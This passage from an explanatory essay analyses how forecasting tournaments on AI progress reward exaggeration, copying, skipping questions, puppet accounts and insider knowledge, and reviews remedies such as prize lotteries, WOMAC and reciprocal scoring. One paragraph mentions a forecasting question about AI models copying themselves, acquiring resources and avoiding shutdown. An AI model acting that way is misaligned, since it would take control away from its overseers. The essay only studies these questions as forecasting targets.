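
independent ones would. However large N becomes, this number stays below 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.05 makes even an unlimited number of questions equivalent to at most 20 independent ones, which in the example was few enough for exaggeration to pay. A correlation of 0.2 makes them equivalent to at most five.

Questions about AI benchmarks may well be correlated in this way. One strong new model can raise the best scores on several benchmarks, and someone who expects faster progress than the crowd will probably forecast higher scores than the crowd on all of them. If she overstates her view on every question, she will tend to win or lose on all of them together. Metaculus reduces the incentive to overstate when it gives related questions less weight, but it can only do this if the organisers have noticed that the questions are related.

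The calculation is different for an entrant who expects to win a large part of the pool. If the squares of everyone else's positive totals add up to R, her share is

S² / (S² + R)

This curve bends upwards while her share is below a quarter, so she gains from a more variable total. Above a quarter it bends downwards, and she gains from a steadier one. The squared rule therefore gives most prizewinners some reason to extremise and a dominant leader some reason to hedge. In Sylvain's recalculation of past Metaculus tournaments, the top forecaster's share under the squared rule averaged 21%, so even typical winners may gain from gambling.

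The exponential rule that Metaculus used before 2024 gave entrants a stronger reason to exaggerate. Each question multiplied an entrant's take by the ratio of her probability for the outcome to the crowd's. If she believes that the chance of a Yes is q, the crowd says c, and she reports p, the expected multiplier is

p × q/c + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − c)

This is a straight line in p, like the faulty linear score. If she believes 80% and the crowd says 60%, reporting 80% multiplies her winnings by 1.17 on average, and reporting 100% multiplies them by 1.33. More independent questions wouldn't have removed the incentive to exaggerate, because the expected multipliers compound from one question to the next. The rule is based on the Kelly criterion, which favours honest probabilities because they maximise long-run growth. Maximising the expected prize from one tournament is a different goal, at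 least while a forecaster's share of the pool is small.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Since no deterministic contest can be strictly incentive compatible, Witkowski and colleagues choose the winner partly at random. They call their method the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it according to their score:

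chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so an organiser could use 1 minus the Brier score. In the case of the two forecasters, where she believes 80% and he reports 90%, her chances are as follows:

| Her report | ELF, if the event happens | ELF, if it doesn't | ELF, by her own estimate | Highest score wins, by her own estimate |
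|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% | 80% |

Honesty is now the better choice because, as with a Peer score on a single question, she can't affect his score, so she does best by maximising her own.

The subtraction is essential. Dividing each person's score by the sum of all the scores would also produce chances that add up to 100%, but that sum depends on the outcome. In this example, both forecasters score badly if the event doesn't happen, so each point then adds more to a forecaster's chance of winning. This gives her a reason to lower her forecast. Reporting 70% instead of 80% would raise her chance from 52.5% to 52.9%.

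ELF's weakness is that it gives better forecasters very little advantage. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other mechanism that rewards honest forecasts is more likely to pick the more accurate forecaster. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning under ELF can exceed 2/n. With the 551 entrants of the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, even a flawless forecaster would have less than a 0.4% chance of the prize. Extra questions don't help, because ELF with many questions is equivalent to picking one of them at random and holding the lottery on that.

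A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for every question. The winner of each lottery gets one point, and whoever has the most points gets the whole prize. A good forecaster has slightly better odds on each question, so over enough independent questions the best forecaster is almost certain to win.

I-ELF guarantees honesty only if entrants believe that the questions are independent, meaning that learning the answer to one wouldn't change their forecast for another. A point affects who wins only when the race is close. If outcomes move together, the race may be close mainly in cases where, say, AI progress turns out to be fast. An entrant then does best to report the probability of a Yes in those cases, which may differ from the overall probability. Plain ELF still rewards honest forecasts when questions are related, but it can't reliably find the best forecaster. No mechanism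 can do so for every kind of related question. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if all the questions are copies of one another, the rest add no information beyond the first.

Neither version can use the log score, because it has no lower limit and could produce a negative chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest can reliably favour forecasters with better expected log scores. Metaculus, whose Peer scores are based on logarithms, would therefore have to change its scoring to adopt either version. It could put a limit on the log score by restricting forecasts to between 1% and 99%. But it could not then distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, and it chose the log score partly for its sensitivity to rare events.

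The number of questions is an even bigger obstacle. Frongillo and colleagues show that I-ELF needs on the order of n log n questions to find a near-optimal forecaster among n entrants. If everyone reported honestly, choosing the highest score would need only on the order of log n. Going from 100 entrants to 1,000 multiplies the first number by 15 and the second by 1.5. Their lower bound for I-ELF in large fields is (n/4) × ln n questions, or about 870 for 551 entrants. The Metaculus Cup has about 65. The bound comes from a very easy case, where one forecaster is perfect and everyone else is certain of the wrong answer every time. Even then, with too few questions, one of the others is likely to win by luck.

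Frongillo and colleagues propose an alternative that tolerates slight dishonesty. In return, the number of questions needed grows only with log n, where n is the number of entrants, which is much slower than under I-ELF. The organiser draws the winner at random, with chances proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small number. Metaculus's old exponential shares used a similar formula, but here the small η prevents any one forecast from changing the chances very much, so a sensible entrant's report will stay within 4η of their belief. The number of questions is large even for small contests, however. To be 90% sure of picking someone whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best among 551 entrants, the published guarantee requires about 186,000 questions. If all entrants were honest, the corresponding guarantee for choosing the highest scorer would require about 1,700. These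 are worst-case figures, and a real contest might need far fewer questions.

Real contests also tend to release their questions over several months. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends I-ELF to this situation. The organiser can select a forecaster after every round, and honesty remains strictly the best policy for entrants who care about being selected in any later round. As with I-ELF, this holds only if entrants believe that the questions are independent.

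### Why contests still pay the top scores

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues wrote in *WOMAC* (August 2025) that, to the best of their knowledge, no meaningful competition had ever used I-ELF or Frongillo and colleagues' alternative. They think one important reason is that both methods rely on chance, so an organiser would sometimes have to explain to the highest scorer why someone else had won.

An organiser who is willing to divide the prize doesn't need a lottery. The impossibility theorem applies to contests with a single winner, and the ELF formula can instead set each entrant's share of the money, so that honest reporting maximises everyone's expected payment. But these shares vary as little as the lottery chances do. If 551 people divided $5,000 this way, they would get about $9 each on average and nobody could get more than about $18. The same small spread put Metaculus off proportional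 payments. Sempere and Lawsen, who also suggest prize lotteries, point out that if the chances of winning differ too little, entrants have little reason to work on their forecasts, and if the chances rise too steeply with the score, the incentive to gamble returns.

Tournaments also offer rewards other than money. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and travel to a conference. A place near the top of a leaderboard can be worth more to a forecaster's career than a few hundred dollars, so a lottery for the cash wouldn't stop people from gambling for the ranking. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, although organisers might then have to offer more money. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less of the leaderboard during a contest, because entrants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

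Srinivasan and colleagues propose a way to choose winners without a lottery. Their method, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), compares each forecast with a combined forecast from the best other entrants instead of with the actual outcome. In their preferred version, the organiser finds the entrants who scored best against the real outcomes, leaves out the person being scored, and averages the others' forecasts on each question. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. Ordinary scoring heavily penalises someone who forecast 6%, even though that person was just unlucky. WOMAC might compare the same forecast with a reference of 4% and give it a very good score.

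The theory behind this is that gambling is attractive because outcomes are noisy evidence of the true probabilities. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honest reporting would be an equilibrium if an organiser could score forecasts against the true probabilities. Nobody could then gain by misreporting while everyone else was honest. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about making honesty strictly best whatever the others do. However, nobody knows the true probabilities, and the proof doesn't cover WOMAC's estimates of them.

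Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, using 50 questions and the 1,683 people who had answered all of them. They repeatedly scored everyone on a random selection of 5 to 40 questions and checked how well those scores predicted Brier scores on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted them better than Brier scores on the same selection did, so WOMAC would have been better at identifying skill in this contest. The test can't show whether people would forecast more honestly under WOMAC, because they made these forecasts under different rules.

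WOMAC could also give entrants a reason to predict what the leading forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the organiser selects those forecasters by their results and the weaker ones have little influence on the reference. But an entrant who is right when the leading group is wrong would still lose points for disagreeing with it. That would be a serious flaw in a contest on AI progress if the best forecasters all underestimated the same breakthrough.

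## What else do contests reward besides accuracy?

Entrants can do well by skipping hard questions or copying other people's forecasts, as well as by exaggerating, hedging or knowing more about AI than their rivals. A few can find out the answer at work. Sempere and Lawsen catalogued many of these problems in 2021, and Metaculus has since fixed some of them.

### Choosing easy questions

A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and says so, expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q). That is 0.09 if q is 10%, 0.21 if it is 30% and 0.25 if it is 50%. If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should therefore skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, because she can expect answering it to worsen her average even if she knows the probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whatever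 the outcome. For example, the best score a 45% forecast can get is 0.45², or about 0.20.

Some platforms compare each forecaster with the crowd instead, so different questions are worth skipping. Sempere's example is a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The difference between 3% and 0% is large for people living below the dam, but on Good Judgment Open's scale, a forecaster who was sure it wouldn't fail could beat a crowd forecast of 3% by only 0.0018. Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so correcting this forecast would have lowered their average lead.

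A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds Good Judgment Open's software, wrote in the same online discussion that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem. He also thought it was right to draw forecasters to the questions where they can most improve the crowd's forecast. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes most of the incentive to skip questions where a forecaster's lead would be small, because even a lead of 0.0018 increases the total. Metaculus adds up Peer scores this way and counts skipped questions as zero. Entrants still have limited time and will probably spend it where the crowd seems most wrong. Sempere has tried multiplying the scores on important questions to counter this.

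The 2020 Metaculus tournament on AI progress required entrants to forecast all of the roughly 30 questions in a round to qualify for its prizes. This prevented people from picking only easy questions, but it also meant that an expert on computer chips had to forecast language benchmarks, and the quickest way to do that was to copy someone else's forecasts.

### Copying the crowd

Contests can also reward copying other forecasters. In the earlier Peer score example, three forecasters gave an event chances of 80%, 60% and 30%. Someone who knows nothing about the question could enter their average, 56.7%. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.188, while the others average 0.230. If it doesn't happen, the copier gets 0.321 and the others average 0.363. The copier beats the average forecaster by 0.042 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never does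 worse than the average forecaster, and does better whenever people disagree.

Copying the combined forecast tends to earn points if a platform subtracts the average of the individual scores, as Metaculus does with Peer scores. If the platform subtracts the combined forecast's score instead, copying earns exactly zero, the same as not forecasting. The Cultivate Labs developer said this made copying pointless under his company's usual scores.

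Until late 2023, Metaculus's main ranking used a points system that rewarded forecasting on many questions, even if the forecasts were copied. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median without thinking. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community prediction.

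Copied forecasts also make the combined forecast slower to react to news. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters copy a median of 20% and never update. A developer then announces a strong new model, and the other 40 move to 70%. An unweighted median stays at 20%, but without the copiers it would rise to 70%. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. Copying isn't always harmful, since a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it slightly may improve it.

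The main remedy for copying the crowd is to hide the community prediction at first, and Metaculus can give this hidden period more weight than its share of the question's duration. If the period counts for 50% of the coverage, someone who arrives afterwards can get at most 50%. The strictest version is the spot score, which normally counts only the forecast standing when the community prediction appears, so copying it afterwards doesn't help.

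On questions scored over their whole life, people can still start copying the community prediction once the hidden period ends. Suppose the hidden period is the first fifth of every question and has no extra weight, and the community prediction beats the average forecaster by a steady margin. Someone who starts copying when it ends then gets 80% of the points they would have earned by copying from the start, and about 64% of the prize under the squared rule. Entrants can also copy a prediction market or another platform that has the same question. The 2020 rules banned them from forecasting the tournament's questions on other sites, such as Hypermind, but no organiser can stop people from reading those sites. Hiding the community prediction also has a drawback for the sponsor, who may want to see it most when a question is new.

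### Keeping useful evidence private

When a contest scores entrants against each other, helping a rival lowers an entrant's own score. In the same example, Ana gave the event an 80% chance and earned a Peer score of +63.4 when it happened, partly because Caro had said 30%. If Ana had posted her evidence and persuaded Caro to say 80% too, Ana would have scored +14.4. In a field of hundreds, persuading one rival barely lowers an entrant's score, but a comment that persuades everyone eliminates the entrant's lead.

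Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus's top ten forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 60% of their questions, with a median of 9%. These low rates are weak evidence that competition discourages sharing, since writing comments takes time and there is no comparison with a site where sharing wouldn't hurt a forecaster's ranking. One top-ten forecaster gave stronger evidence, saying they had come to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share.

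The organisers of the 2020 AI tournament tried to make entrants share some information. To win a prize in the second or third round, entrants had to post at least three comments on that round's questions. Sempere and Lawsen write that the organisers added this rule because the first round had drawn very few forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen may have meant few comments, since requiring comments seems an odd way to attract forecasts. With about 30 questions to choose from, an entrant could easily post three comments without revealing anything useful.

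Organisers can also pay for reasoning directly. The 2020 tournament set aside $6,500 of its $50,000 for the five best essays on the long-term future of AI, and the Metaculus Cup has paid for comments. Judges have to assess essays and comments before anyone knows who was right, so they may reward a well-written argument that turns out to be wrong.

Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each forecaster partly for their own accuracy and partly for how much the combined forecast improves on a starting estimate. Forecasters would then gain from correcting each other's mistakes. However, the sponsor couldn't fix the budget in advance, because a group that shared information well would earn more in total. Dividing a fixed pool according to these scores would make the forecasters compete with each other again.

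False information is a more serious risk where more money is at stake. In 2017 a group calling itself Delphi Analytica published a poll, apparently fake, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before closing at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the group mainly wanted to fool people, and that moving the market was a secondary aim. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this an urgent problem for forecasting tournaments, which were small.

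### Questions that can resolve early

A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can usually resolve early only as Yes. Sempere and Lawsen show how large the incentive to misreport becomes if a platform averages scores only until the question resolves.

Suppose a question is open for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens two weeks in, and if it doesn't happen then, it never will. A forecaster enters p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the other 50. If the event happens, the question closes and the average Brier score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the average includes 50 weeks of perfect scores, so the first two weeks add only 2/52 of p². The expected penalty is

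0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast p is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, while a forecast of 74% has one of 0.026, so the dishonest forecaster looks about three times as accurate.

Counting the weeks after an early resolution as zero repairs this. The Yes term then also gets a weight of 2/52, and the expected penalty becomes

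(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

which is lowest at 10%. Zero is a perfect Brier score, but everyone who forecast gets it for the remaining weeks, so nobody gains by misreporting.

The incentive is larger if the window is shorter. A 1% chance that an event happens on the first day of a two-year question, and otherwise never, would justify a forecast of about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they seem to have entered the 1% as 1 in their formula.)

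Their evidence that this affects real forecasts is thin. On Good Judgment Open, the crowd's probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started high and then fell, which roughly fits the incentive. But this is one question, and they don't think forecasters were deliberately exploiting the incentive. Forecasters may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts do well.

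Metaculus had already fixed this by 2021, but Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site on technology and security, still used the flawed average. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw since the US government tournament in which its superforecasters became known. It had told the organisers, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Good Judgment used a proper rule on the platform where its superforecasters work for clients. The flaw doesn't affect questions that can only resolve on a fixed date, such as Good Judgment Open's 2026 question about the top score on Humanity's Last Exam.

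Correct averaging doesn't remove an impatient forecaster's incentive to favor outcomes that would be scored sooner. One of CSET-Foretell's top forecasters commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No would probably take four or five years, by which time he wouldn't care about his score.

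### Extra accounts

The most obvious abuse is entering twice to collect two prizes, which Metaculus's rules forbid. A forecaster can also benefit from extra accounts that are meant to lose. Suppose her log score on a question is −0.4 and ten rivals each have −0.5, so her Peer score is +10. If she adds five accounts that give the actual outcome only a 5% chance, they lower the average of the others and raise her Peer score to +93.

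But each rival's Peer score also rises, from −1 to about +83. Before she added the puppets, she had the only positive score on this question, and now she is only slightly ahead of ten others, so the trick would shrink her share of a fixed prize pool if everyone answers the same questions. It works best on questions that few others have answered, as Sempere and Lawsen also note. Requiring entrants to answer every question therefore protects against puppets as well as cherry-picking.

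The usual safeguard is to verify the identity of prizewinners, as Metaculus did in the 2020 tournament. This would catch a person claiming two prizes but not an account designed to lose.

### Disputed rulings

Contests reward people for predicting the organiser's ruling, which isn't always the same as predicting AI progress. For example, a question might ask whether an AI system will reach a certain benchmark score. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an independent group will measure such a score, and a further 30% chance that only the developer will report one. If the organiser is equally likely to accept or reject the developer's figure, the best forecast is 20% + 15% = 35%. A reader who wants to know how capable AI will be can't tell how much of that 35% depends on a guess about the organiser's ruling.

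Organisers try to prevent disputes with very specific criteria. For example, the rules of Accrue's *Google Gemini 3 score on LMArena by December 31*, a market on a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, specify the page and column to use, require a setting called style control to be off, and set the deadline at noon US Eastern time on 31 December 2025. If the website is down then, the market stays open until the site is back up. Such detailed rules also reward traders for knowing the difference between two versions of the same leaderboard.

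When a question's resolution criteria fail, someone has to decide the outcome. In the 2020 tournament, Metaculus could resolve every question at its own discretion, and it dropped the requirement to forecast a question if it proved ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* concludes that real-money platforms handled their disputes about as well as possible.

### People who already know the answer

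Employees of an AI company may know a model's release date or benchmark scores weeks before the public does. The best-documented cases of people apparently using such knowledge come from Polymarket, where they can win far more than in a tournament. In December 2025, several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Four of the accounts together made over $13,000 (The Information, *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*), more than the entire prize pool of the ACX/Metaculus contest.

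The winners of those bets may just have been lucky or well informed, but in at least one other case OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't disclose the person's name or trades. The Wired report also describes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts on events such as the releases of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. One person can open several accounts, so this could be anything from one insider to 13.

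Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for such patterns in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets on all subjects. They scored each trader's activity in each market on five signals, including how large the bets were and how soon before the event they were made. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than expected. However, profitability was one of the five signals, so the selection method may explain some of that success rate. Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence without direct evidence of what a trader knew.

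In the largest case involving a technology company so far, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with making about $1.2 million on Polymarket through insider trading. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million after looking at confidential data. The bets were on which people would top Google's annual search rankings, not on AI models, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Sidley expects arguments over whether the relevant commodities law covers such bets.

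Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps people who want information, because it moves the price towards the truth. Markets have used this argument themselves, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have actively courted people with inside information. Insider trading does seem to make the price more accurate on the day, but a price that becomes accurate only 40 hours before a launch is of little use for planning. If outsiders expect to lose to insiders, they may also stop trading, which would make the price less accurate in the months when no insider knows the answer.

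The argument is much weaker for a tournament. An insider with enough money can move a market price a long way, but a single forecast of 99% hardly changes the median of 300 forecasts. The tournament would pay the insider for almost no gain in accuracy.

Time-averaged scores give tournaments some protection against inside information, because learning the answer late barely raises a forecaster's score. Suppose an employee learns two days before the end of a year-long question that the answer is Yes, and moves from 50% to 99.9%. The employee's Peer score rises by about 69 points for those two days, which adds less than half a point to the average for the year. A contest that scores only forecasts made in January gives no advantage to someone who learns the answer later. Neither design helps much against someone who has known the company's plans since January.

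*Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (Sweet, 2026) describes a more direct remedy. Since June 2026, Kalshi has rated new markets for their risk of insider trading or manipulation. It asks traders in high-risk markets where they work and bars those it presumes to be insiders. Kalshi says its screening tools have stopped at least 100 potential insider trades. But a trader who got a tip from a friend at an AI company would still pass an employment check.

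Some forecasters can also influence the outcome they are predicting. Sweet mentions an investigation into whether a former US congressman bet that he would skip a speech he had said he would attend. An AI company's staff could delay a release or influence whether the company raises a model's danger rating, a subject of the AI Digest survey. A tournament prize of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to tempt anyone to do this, but a large position on a prediction market might.

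## How can a contest pay for forecasts that take years to check?

Many of the AI questions sponsors care about most, such as whether AI will be able to do nearly all human work by 2043, won't resolve for decades. Few entrants will work hard for a prize that far away. Suppose a forecaster discounts the future at 10% a year, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 to her today. A $1,000 prize is then worth $621 to her if it arrives in five years, $149 in 20 years, and 86 cents in 2100. If she also has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the 20-year prize is worth about $15, which hardly pays for an hour of research. The organiser could invest the money, but at a 5% return $1,000 grows to $2,653 in 20 years, which is still worth only $394 to her today.

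Questions about human extinction have a further problem, because forecasters can collect a prize only if humanity survives. A forecaster who cares only about the money therefore does best by predicting 0%, whatever she believes.

### Impatience can distort forecasts too

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that on questions that can resolve early only as Yes, a proper scoring rule stops being proper if forecasters are impatient and receive their reward as soon as the question resolves. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving after one year, a 10% chance of arriving after ten, and a 70% chance of not arriving by then. At a discount rate of 10%, a reward after one year is worth 2.36 times as much to her as the same reward after ten. With Brier scoring, her best report is

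(0.3 + 0.2 × 1.36) ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.36) = 45%

although she believes 30%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in Metaculus data. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date with 798 that could resolve early, but only as Yes. Events that the most active forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's forecasts on the two types of question. They estimate that an event with a true chance of 30% gets an average forecast of 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if the question could resolve early.

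Impatience may not be the main cause of this gap. The median forecast was made only 118 days ahead. At a discount rate of 10% a year, even someone who expected a Yes to come immediately and a No to take 118 days would raise a 30% forecast only to 30.7%. Forecasters might be much more impatient for reputation points than for money, or they might overestimate how fast things change. Forecasts were too low on questions about whether something would *not* happen. Impatience could explain this, but so could overestimating change, because someone who overestimates the chance that a minister will resign also underestimates the chance that the minister will stay. The pattern therefore doesn't support Hoga and Lehmann's argument against a general bias toward expecting change.

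Their preferred remedy is to reward everyone on the same date, whatever happens, as contests that pay all their prizes at the end already do. This removes the reason to favour early outcomes, but for a 20-year question nobody gets anything for 20 years.

### Paying for predictions of other forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method by which an organiser can pay forecasters the day they forecast, even if the question is about 2100. The organiser recruits people with good track records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Members share evidence within their group, and each enters a forecast. The organiser pays each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If that median is 12%, a forecast of 15% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 40% gets one of 0.0784.

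This could work because forecasters who can't communicate need a common answer to aim for. If each group expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

Other equilibria are possible, however. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. This argument assumes that everyone who does the modelling reaches the same answer.

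In June 2021, Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring in a randomised experiment. The final sample of 1,284 people, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. In one group, the five people with the most accurate forecasts won a bonus. In another, bonuses went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the experimenters drew five winners at random.

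On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group, so both kinds of scoring improved accuracy. Going by the published standard errors, the difference between the two scored groups could be off by about 0.14 either way, so the experiment can't establish that the methods work equally well. When Karger and colleagues scored each person's whole range of estimates instead of the midpoint, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, a statistically significant difference), and the control group scored −0.32.

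The bigger limitation is that participants predicted the forecasts of a fixed panel rather than each other's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, therefore describes the experiment as closer to scoring against a proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters on the panel also had a reason to be accurate, because they were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Neither group would have that reason on a question about 2100.

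Karger and colleagues used the full method in the summer of 2020, when two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, but agreement between good forecasters is weak evidence that they are right. Although nobody can check the rankings directly, the forecasters also predicted how many people would die, and their predictions were too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, similar to other projections at the time, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and there were almost 317,000 by late September.

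### Does reciprocal scoring just reward guessing the consensus?

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. She would earn the most by reporting 10%. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If she gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, her best report is

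(40% + 3 × 10%) ÷ 4 = 17.5%

A bigger prize would bring it even closer to 10%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone receives unbiased information, so each forecaster expects the others' average to match her own best estimate.

Karger and colleagues reply that entrants have little reason to expect bias from people with excellent track records. But superforecasters earned those records on short-term questions, so someone might reasonably trust their forecasts about next year's elections while doubting their forecasts about AI in 2040.

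A forecaster might also have evidence that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams would rarely miss it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But the person who finds it also has to persuade much of the team before the median moves far. That may be easy with a new statistic but hard with an unpopular argument about how AI will develop.

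There is some evidence that forecasters mostly stay honest anyway. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also used reciprocal scoring, and should eventually provide a better test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's organisers plan to compare forecasters' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also want to learn whether people who predict other participants' forecasts well make more reliable long-range forecasts.

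### Unpaid questions, stand-ins and peer prediction

A simpler method is to make entrants answer long-range questions to qualify for prizes on short-term ones, as Metaculus did with unscored questions in its 2020 tournament on AI progress. However, entrants lose nothing by guessing on the long-range questions. The control group in the 2021 experiment gives a rough idea of the effect, since its members knew that nobody would score them. They spent a median of 37 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 and 44 minutes in the scored groups, and their forecasts were less accurate. Unpaid answers are therefore probably worse than paid ones but not worthless.

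Organisers can also pay for forecasts on short-term questions that stand in for the long-term one. A benchmark score in 2028, for example, might indicate whether AI is on course to do most jobs by 2043. Such questions help settle a long-term disagreement only if the two sides expect different short-term results or would interpret the same result differently. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive.

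In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), a podcast interview, Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes a test of whether short-term questions could narrow a long-term disagreement. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. On average over its possible answers, the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

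One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A Yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance, so the possibility of a Yes added less than 0.01 percentage points to the change they expected. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause one of a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years. Short-term questions may work better for forecasts of AI capabilities, because capabilities have more intermediate steps that can be measured.

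The participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project and hardly converged. This is also evidence against the assumption in the Anna, Bob and Charlie example that people who do serious work will reach the same answer.

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people's answers against other people's. Karger and colleagues describe another, choice-matching, in which each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. Part of each person's score depends on how accurate the predictions were among people who chose the same answer. Someone who believes AI will pass a milestone before 2040 will probably expect people who share that belief to make the best predictions, so she has a reason to join them by answering honestly. The proof that choice-matching rewards honesty requires, among other things, that everyone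 starts with the same assumptions about how common each opinion is.

Karger and colleagues cite only modest tests. A related method, Bayesian truth serum, made answers to online surveys more honest. In another study, 167 people forecast films' box-office revenue by predicting each other's forecasts, but the study had no control group. Honest answers can also be wrong, since respondents may have done no research.

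A prediction market could use the same idea by settling early trades at a later market price instead of waiting for the event. Traders would then profit from anticipating what others will come to believe. As with reciprocal scoring, the weakness is that traders who expect the others to be wrong would have a reason to bet on the others' view instead of their own.

### Paying for arguments

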